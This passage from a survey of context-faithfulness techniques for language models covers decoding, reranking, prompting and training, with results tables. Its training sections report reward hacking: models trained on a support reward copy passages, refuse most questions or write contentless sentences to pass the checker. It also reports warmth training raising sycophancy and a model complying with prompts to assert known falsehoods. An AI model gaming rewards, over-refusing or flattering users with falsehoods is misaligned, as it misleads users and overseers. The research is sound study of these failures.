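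Human annotators judged 200 XSum summaries from each method. Informativeness is the percentage of times they chose a method's summary as the most informative of five, minus the percentage of times they chose it as the least informative.

| Method | No factual error (%) | Informativeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 45.0 | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 1.8 |
| Beam search with ranking | 49.5 | 1.0 |
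| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 17.7 |

With 200 summaries, the 6-point gain from ranking could be due to chance, but the 13-point gain from lookahead is more convincing. On CNN/Daily Mail, 98 per cent of beam search's summaries were already free of errors, which left almost no room for improvement.

Greedy decoding took 0.39 seconds per summary, ranking by a single score took 0.77 and lookahead took 3.00. Ranking is faster than lookahead because it checks only ten finished summaries, but it can't produce a faithful summary if none of the ten is faithful.

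Lookahead reduced rewording slightly. Compared with beam search, it raised faithfulness by 30 per cent in relative terms and lowered a measure of how far summaries depart from the article's wording by 7 per cent. Some loss of rewording is unsurprising, because lookahead uses a version of BERT-Precision, which rewards copied words. Adding a reward for rewording reversed part of the loss but slightly reduced faithfulness.

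*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) ranks summaries by their consistency with the article and their agreement with other samples from the same model. Including agreement helps when a checker wrongly favours an unusual summary, because the other samples are unlikely to contain the same error. It could do harm when the model makes the same mistake in most samples, because summaries with that mistake would then agree with the majority.

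### When the score that picks an answer also grades it

A method that picks the candidate with the highest score will do well on that score. Wan and colleagues show this by ranking the same XSum candidates with one measure at a time. FactCC and QuestEval are automatic faithfulness scores (higher is better), and DAE is an error rate.

| Candidates ranked by | FactCC | DAE errors (%) | QuestEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
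| Model probability (beam search) | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| Weighted combination | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

Ranking by FactCC almost doubles the FactCC score but leaves the other two scores unchanged. A paper reporting only FactCC could present this as a breakthrough, although FactCC's correlation with human judgments on XSum is 0.07. Ranking by the weighted combination improves all three scores, but the combination includes all three measures, so this isn't independent evidence either.

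The evidence for lookahead is stronger because it used only the BERT-Precision score but also improved on other metrics. DAE errors fell from 63.5 to 50.0 per cent and QuestEval rose from 37.1 to 39.2, although FactCC barely changed.

KCTS has a similar problem. Choi and colleagues report that it scores higher than the fine-tuned model on the classifier that guides it (98.3 to 97.9) but well below it on UniEval (91.8 to 95.2).

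A checker's mistakes tend to matter more as the number of candidates grows. Suppose a checker mistakenly approves 5 per cent of unfaithful answers. If it checks eight unfaithful candidates and its errors are independent, it has a 34 per cent chance of approving at least one, and the reranker will then pick an approved one.

A checker can also agree well with people overall and still be a poor reranker. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out that a reranker has to order the answers to a single prompt. If a judge gave every answer to an easy question 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.3, its scores would track quality across questions, but it would be choosing at random among the answers to each question.

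Some scores are also high when there is nothing to check. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers written with retrieved passages scored about 0.90 for faithfulness, while answers written without any passage scored 0.978. The measure only detects contradictions with the passage, and without a passage there can be none. A reranker using this measure could rank vague answers above specific ones for the same reason, unless a second score measures whether they address the question.

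### Accept-or-Repair

Most of these methods generate alternatives whether or not the first attempt was good. Accept-or-Repair, which Lee and colleagues introduced in October 2026, first checks an ordinary answer and replaces it only if it fails. For short answers, it works as follows:

1. The model samples an answer with the passage in the prompt. If the answer's exact words occur in the passage, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, the program returns it.
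2. Otherwise, the model also answers without the passage. If this answer from memory isn't in the passage, the program won't accept it as a replacement. Lee and colleagues call this the memory veto.
3. The model writes a replacement with CAD. The program returns it if it occurs in the passage.
4. If not, the model tries once more, this time contrasting the normal prompt with one that tells it to ignore the passage. The same check applies.
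5. If both replacements fail, the program returns the first one that gives an answer and that the veto doesn't exclude. If there is none, it returns the original answer.

In one NQ-Swap passage, the voice of Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2* is Neal Dahlen instead of Jay Baruchel. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Jay Baruchel", which is not in the passage. The first replacement, from CAD, was the same name, but the second was "Neal Dahlen", which the program accepted.

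Multiple-choice questions need a different veto because the answer is a letter. The program compares the words of each option with the passage. If the model chose an option from memory and another option matches the passage better, the program blocks the chosen letter while the model writes replacement answers.

The table shows average scores for six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Cost is the number of tokens processed, relative to sampling. The strict prompt is an instruction to use only the passage, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training.

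| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Average | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 | 67.5 | 1.00 |
| Strict prompt | 62.5 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 1.03 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 | 70.3 | 1.18 |
| CAD with strict prompt | 69.9 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 1.21 |
| Accept-or-Repair, strict-prompt replacements | 67.9 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 1.56 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 1.71 |

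The strict prompt alone gained 2.2 points on counterfactual passages with almost no downside. It also worked fairly well inside Accept-or-Repair. When the replacements came from the strict prompt instead of contrastive decoding, the average was 71.9, still above every competing method. This version doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so it could run on a model that returns only text.

Contrastive replacements work better than strict-prompt ones when the model has to override a false memory. On NQ-Swap, they raised the score by 8.3 points over sampling, compared with 4.2 for strict-prompt replacements.

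Much of the benefit comes from leaving good answers unchanged. When Lee and colleagues used CAD only on answers that failed the check, without the veto, CAD's score rose from 72.6 to 76.0 on ordinary passages and stayed about the same on counterfactual ones. The check also saves time. On ordinary passages, the program accepted 82 to 86 per cent of first answers at once, and with Qwen3-8B the program took 1.30 times as long as sampling, about the same as CAD.

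Accept-or-Repair's lead over other methods depends partly on one benchmark. FaithEval's multiple-choice questions make up half of the counterfactual score, and the memory veto alone adds 6.4 points there. Without FaithEval, Accept-or-Repair leads the next-best method by only 1.6 points.

### What an exact-word check can't judge

Accept-or-Repair turned only 4 of 24,639 correct first answers on ordinary passages into errors. In those 4 cases, the passage contained the answer only inside a longer word, such as "Ghana" in "Ghanaian". CAD turned 12.2 per cent of correct answers into errors, and sampling again did so for 2.7 per cent.

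The figure of 4 is so low partly because the test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly. In these datasets that wording nearly always comes from the passage, so the check accepts almost every answer that the test counts as correct. When two language models judged the answers and allowed paraphrases, Accept-or-Repair spoiled 1.6 to 1.7 per cent of correct answers, still far below CAD's 5.9 to 7.8 per cent.

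On ordinary passages, the gain of 2.3 points also fell to 0.3 with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, and the published averages imply a loss of about 0.3 with Gemma 4. Most of the original gain was apparently in wording rather than correctness. The improvement on NQ-Swap is more solid, at 7.1 points with Gemma as the judge. It was only 3.9 with Qwen, but Qwen wrongly rejected 35 per cent of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

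NQ-Swap suits the check particularly well because its altered passages no longer mention the true answer. The check caught 99.5 per cent of answers given from memory, compared with 54 to 55 per cent for an entailment model or for asking the model to check itself. Outside this dataset, a passage that corrects a fact often mentions the old one too. If a passage said that *True Blue* came out in 1986 and not, as many believe, in 1985, the answer "1985" would pass the check.

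An answer can also pass when the model misreads the passage, for example by giving *True Blue* the date of *Ray of Light*.

For sentences, Lee and colleagues use a looser check, which ignores function words such as "the" and "in" and any words that appear in the question, but requires every other word in the sentence to occur somewhere in the passage. On one-sentence answers, this check raised the share of correct answers from 64.9 to 73.3 per cent on NQ-Swap and from 88.6 to 89.3 per cent on ordinary passages.

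Even this check would reject much good writing. "*True Blue* followed two years later" is a fair paraphrase of the album sentence, which dates *Like a Virgin* to 1984 and *True Blue* to 1986. It would fail because the passage doesn't contain "followed", "years" or "later". CoDe's friendly question about the user's favourite song would fail too. The program would then use CAD, which tends to pass the check easily because it recites the passage.

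An entailment model could replace word matching and accept paraphrases. On the short-answer tests, this change reduced Accept-or-Repair's lead over its closest rival from 4.4 points to 2.0. Lee and colleagues didn't test answers longer than a sentence, which would also require a checker to combine facts from different parts of the passage.

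## Prompting, training and what decoding adds to stronger models

Decoding methods adjust a model's output without changing its weights. A developer could instead word the prompt so that the model relies on the source passage, or train the model to do so. If either worked well enough, there would be little reason to compute extra predictions at every token.

### Asking for Bob's opinion

In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented the passage as a person's statement. Their prompt starts with "Bob said", quotes the passage, and adds "in Bob's opinion" to the end of the question. General knowledge helps less with such a question, because Bob could hold any opinion. They also tried an instruction to read the passage, and up to 16 worked examples with either ordinary or counterfactual passages.

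They tested GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions with swapped answers, using only questions that it could answer from memory. The table shows the memorisation ratio in per cent, so lower is better:

| Prompt | No examples | Ordinary examples | Counterfactual examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 |
| Opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 |
| Opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 |

Counterfactual examples produced most of the improvement in faithfulness, even with the plain prompt. Ordinary examples made the model more likely to stick to its memorized answer when the passage contradicted it, probably because it could have answered those examples without the passage.

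The prompts did little harm when the passage was true. Without examples, the combined prompt lowered the share of answers containing the right name from 92.1 to 90.5 per cent. It also helped GPT-3.5 abstain in a test of only 113 news questions. When the retrieved documents lacked the answer, the model correctly chose "I don't know" 87.8 per cent of the time, up from 30.6, and it still got every answerable question right. With the combined prompt and examples, Llama-2-7B-chat declined 91.8 per cent of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 43.5 per cent of the answerable ones, compared with 88.7 per cent for the plain prompt without examples.

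These models are old, and in Lee and colleagues' recent tests, a strict instruction improved results on counterfactual passages by only about 2 points. Their prompt didn't include Bob or worked examples, so they didn't retest the full method. The opinion prompt also seems better suited to short answers than to conversation, where replies might mention Bob.

### Training on faithful and stubborn answers

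Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, trained models on pairs of answers to the same question, one that follows a counterfactual passage and one that ignores it. They built each pair as follows:

1. They took a chain of facts from the public database Wikidata. For example, the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III.
2. They altered the chain. Moore became a citizen of the United States, with Željko Komšić as its head of state.
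3. GPT-4 wrote a passage around the true facts, and a program then swapped in the false names.
4. They wrote two answers to a question about the head of state of Moore's country. The faithful answer reasons through the altered facts to Komšić, and the stubborn one reasons through the true facts to Charles III.

Training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(f)/π₀(f)) − log(π(s)/π₀(s))]).

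Here π(f) and π(s) are the model's probabilities for the faithful and stubborn answers, π₀ is the same model before training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the faithful answer and halving that of the stubborn one lowers the loss to 0.22.

The researchers tested the models on questions of the same kind, in a benchmark called ConFiQA. These are the percentages of answers that followed the passage when it contained one altered fact:

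| Model | Untrained | Opinion prompt with instruction | Context-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 61.5 | 77.3 | 92.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.8 | 32.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 60.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0 | 58.0 | 74.3 |

Training beat prompting on every model, and the prompt made Llama3-8B slightly worse. The paper's headline gains of 35 to 280 per cent are relative increases averaged over three tasks. Qwen2-7B gained 280 per cent largely because it started low. On the hardest task, it rose from 10.0 to 54.9 per cent. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which has no passages, changed by at most about 2 points.

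*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later found that Context-DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 52.0 to 37.5 per cent on FaithEval's counterfactual multiple-choice questions, and from 44.8 to 43.8 per cent on questions with retrieved passages. The model had apparently learned to follow altered passages in one format without becoming more faithful in general.

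The two papers also report different baselines. Si and colleagues measured untrained Llama-3-8B at 69.7 per cent on the single-fact ConFiQA questions, the same rate Bi and colleagues report for their trained model. Bi's team rejected answers that also mentioned the original fact, and the prompts probably differed too. I therefore trust the comparisons within each paper much more than the absolute rates.

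### Rewards that models satisfy by copying

DPO needs preference pairs in advance, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes during training. The studies here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Si and colleagues applied this to 10,000 synthetic questions with short answers, some about counterfactual passages. When they rewarded the model only for correct short answers, it began to copy fragments of the passage even when the task called for full sentences. GPT-4o's rating of the model's long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5 per cent.

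The training method CANOE has the model write a long answer and then a short one. It scores the long answer by substituting it for the source passage and having the model answer the question again. The long answer earns the reward if the model can still get the right short answer from it. This raised Llama-3-8B's FaithEval accuracy from 52.0 to 74.6 per cent and the share of fully supported news summaries from 64.2 to 74.4 per cent, and the average quality rating rose to 79.7. But a long answer can earn the full reward and still contain unsupported claims, as long as they don't prevent the model from reaching the right short answer.

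Rewarding support directly causes a different problem. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a checker to score the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, the reward is

R = s_own + ρ · (s_copied − s_own),

where s_own and s_copied are the shares of the model's own and copied sentences that pass the check. If 80 per cent of its own sentences and 98 per cent of copied ones pass, copying half the answer raises the reward from 80 to 89 per cent without making the model's own sentences any more reliable.

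This happened when they trained Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. All figures are percentages except length:

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Refusals | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
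| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

The plain reward produced short, mostly copied answers. Penalising copying stopped the model from doing this, but it then refused to answer most questions. It also wrote more sentences like "The song was released" when asked about a song. Such sentences pass the check because they contain no new claims.

Pham and colleagues' remedy is to score each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and the model didn't copy it. The program then compares each sentence with every other sentence written for that question. This makes a copied sentence less likely even when it appears in a high-scoring answer, whereas ordinary GRPO makes it more likely along with the rest of the answer.

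Across five test sets, the average number of supported sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its own words rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer, and the share of sentences in its own words that were unsupported fell from 4.7 to 2.9 per cent. Answers became slightly longer and contained less copied text. Two model judges rated them about as useful as the original model's. The main drawback is that the model refuses less often even when the passages don't contain the answer. The copy test also detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing.

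### Shorter and duller answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured how a strict reward affects an answer's content. Their simplest reward is 1 if an answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. They compared it with a reward for covering key points, using a checklist that other models drafted for each question. A combined reward gives 0.5 for full support, up to 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's.

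Under the strict reward, a supported answer that covers no key points scores 1, and a complete answer with one unsupported sentence scores 0. Under the combined reward, both can score 0.5.

The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed rival's, which was not part of the training. All columns except claims are percentages:

| Model and reward | Fully supported | Key points covered | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
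| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4 | 45.9 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 33.4 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Key points only | 9.7 | 54.6 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Combined | 27.3 | 49.9 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6 | 36.4 | 19.4 | 4.6 |
| Support only | 51.2 | 16.3 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Key points only | 14.9 | 52.8 | 34.5 | 5.6 |
| Combined | 38.2 | 46.1 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

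Rewarding only support roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but it made the answers thinner and halved Qwen's creative-writing wins. This kind of reward can therefore make a model duller even on tasks that don't involve a passage. The combined reward improved on the untrained model in both support and creative writing, though its gain in support was much smaller than that from rewarding support alone. Some of the questions came without a passage, so "supported" here covers factuality as well as faithfulness.

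*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar balance for long factual answers. A reward for recalling more facts made the answers longer, and a length penalty stopped them from growing indefinitely.

### Training for warmth

Training for tone can also affect accuracy. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. The training set contained 1,617 conversations, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned five models on this set, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, and compared each with its original version on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

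The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models and conditions, since the average is lower.

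Fine-tuning itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Three models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on cold versions of the same replies ranged from 3 points worse than the original models to 13 points better. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters against 877), but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect.

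This study measures factuality rather than faithfulness, because the models had no passage to follow. Warmth also differs from expressiveness, since a reply can be expressive without flattering anyone. The study is still good evidence that training aimed only at style can change what a model claims, so anyone who trains a model to sound less stilted should measure its errors again afterwards.

### What Anthropic reports

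Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, calls reducing hallucination a core training objective and says that the card reports separate tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations".

Newer models have not improved on every measure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions asked without a source. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its net score is slightly lower. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

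Mythos 5.1 also complies more often with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows are false, if it judges the harm to be low. Anthropic treats this as a lapse in honesty. Benchmarks such as NQ-Swap reward rather similar behaviour, although their falsehoods are in a passage the model is given rather than requested by a system prompt.

### Comparing the techniques directly

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared seven techniques on up to 11 models: fine-tuning, prompting, a procedure in which the model checks the passage's relevance and its own answer, two ways of suppressing attention heads, and two contrastive decoders, COIECD and ACD. When the passage is relevant or conflicting, a model scores a point for giving the passage's answer. When the passage is irrelevant, the model scores a point for repeating the answer it gave without a passage, even if that answer was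 wrong.

No technique did best on all three kinds of passage. On the two more realistic datasets, average gains over the unmodified models were close to zero, because a technique that helped with one kind usually hurt with another. Prompting and self-checking were the most stable.

Hagström and colleagues also listed the best available compromises on Natural Questions, meaning combinations that no other beat on both scores. Three of them were:

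| Model and technique | Follows relevant and conflicting passages (%) | Ignores irrelevant passages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuning | 74.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, ACD | 67.7 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, self-checking | 59.1 | 73.3 |

Decoding falls in the middle here. On DRUID, a fact-checking dataset, self-checking with the 32B model reached 74.3 and 94.1 per cent. The second figure represents only about 16 out of 17 examples, because irrelevant passages make up just 0.4 per cent of DRUID's 4,302 test examples.

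The benchmark also shows how much a simple test can overstate a technique's benefit. On CounterFact, where the passage is a single false sentence, prompting, fine-tuning and one of the attention methods brought every model close to a perfect score on conflicting passages. None of these techniques produced gains nearly as large on the realistic datasets.

### What decoding still adds

CAD's gains were smaller on instruction-tuned models in its original tests, and newer models need less help staying faithful to ordinary passages. In Pham and colleagues' tests, 4.7 per cent of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B wrote without further training were unsupported, compared with 17.9 per cent for the older Llama-3.1-8B. But Bi and colleagues found that newer models were more likely to override a counterfactual passage, so the case for decoding is strongest where the passage contradicts the model's memory.

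Lee and colleagues tested what decoding adds to a prompt in that situation. They ran Accept-or-Repair, which replaces only the answers that fail its check, with a single replacement method and no memory veto. These are average scores for six models:

| Replacement method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Strict prompt | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| CAD | 68.3 | 76.0 |
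| Strict prompt with CAD | 70.1 | 76.3 |

Adding CAD to the strict prompt raised the score on counterfactual passages by 7.1 points without lowering it on ordinary ones. CAD therefore improves on the strict prompt alone, at least when a check limits where the program uses it.

Training may help more than decoding. On ConFiQA, Lee and colleagues raised average F1 from 63.1 to 70.3 with factorized contrastive decoding, while training with CANOE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 58.2 to 80.9. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ. Bi and colleagues expect that prompting or decoding could improve trained models further, but their main experiments don't combine either with training.

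### Where these decoders are hard to use

These decoders need the model's scores for the next token under two or three prompts, and CoDe also needs internal vectors and attention weights. A company that runs an open-weight model has access to all of these. A customer of a commercial model may receive only the text, or scores for a few top tokens. Even with full scores, the customer's program would have to choose each token itself and send it back in a new request for every prompt. Prompting and checking a finished answer both work through any interface.

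Most tests of these decoders use models of up to 32 billion parameters and answers of a few words. Lee and colleagues also tested Accept-or-Repair on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where it still performed best. Both of their papers turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, and CUB left out reasoning models and long passages. The reinforcement-learning studies are closer to how models are used now because they cover long answers and, in Wang and colleagues' case, a small reasoning model. However, they don't test contrastive decoding.

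Reasoning may make models more faithful. In Si and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave the passage's answer to 74.3 per cent of ConFiQA questions, compared with 58.6 per cent for DeepSeek V3. Turning on reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised its score only from 36.0 to 38.7 per cent. On news summaries, R1 was slightly less faithful than V3.

Contrastive decoding might also work less well on a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose the model has written "the passage dates *True Blue* to 1990" in its reasoning. The program can delete the passage for the second prediction, but that line stays in the reasoning, so both predictions would favour 1990 and contrasting them would have little effect. Any benefit would have to come earlier, while the model is still working out what the passage says.
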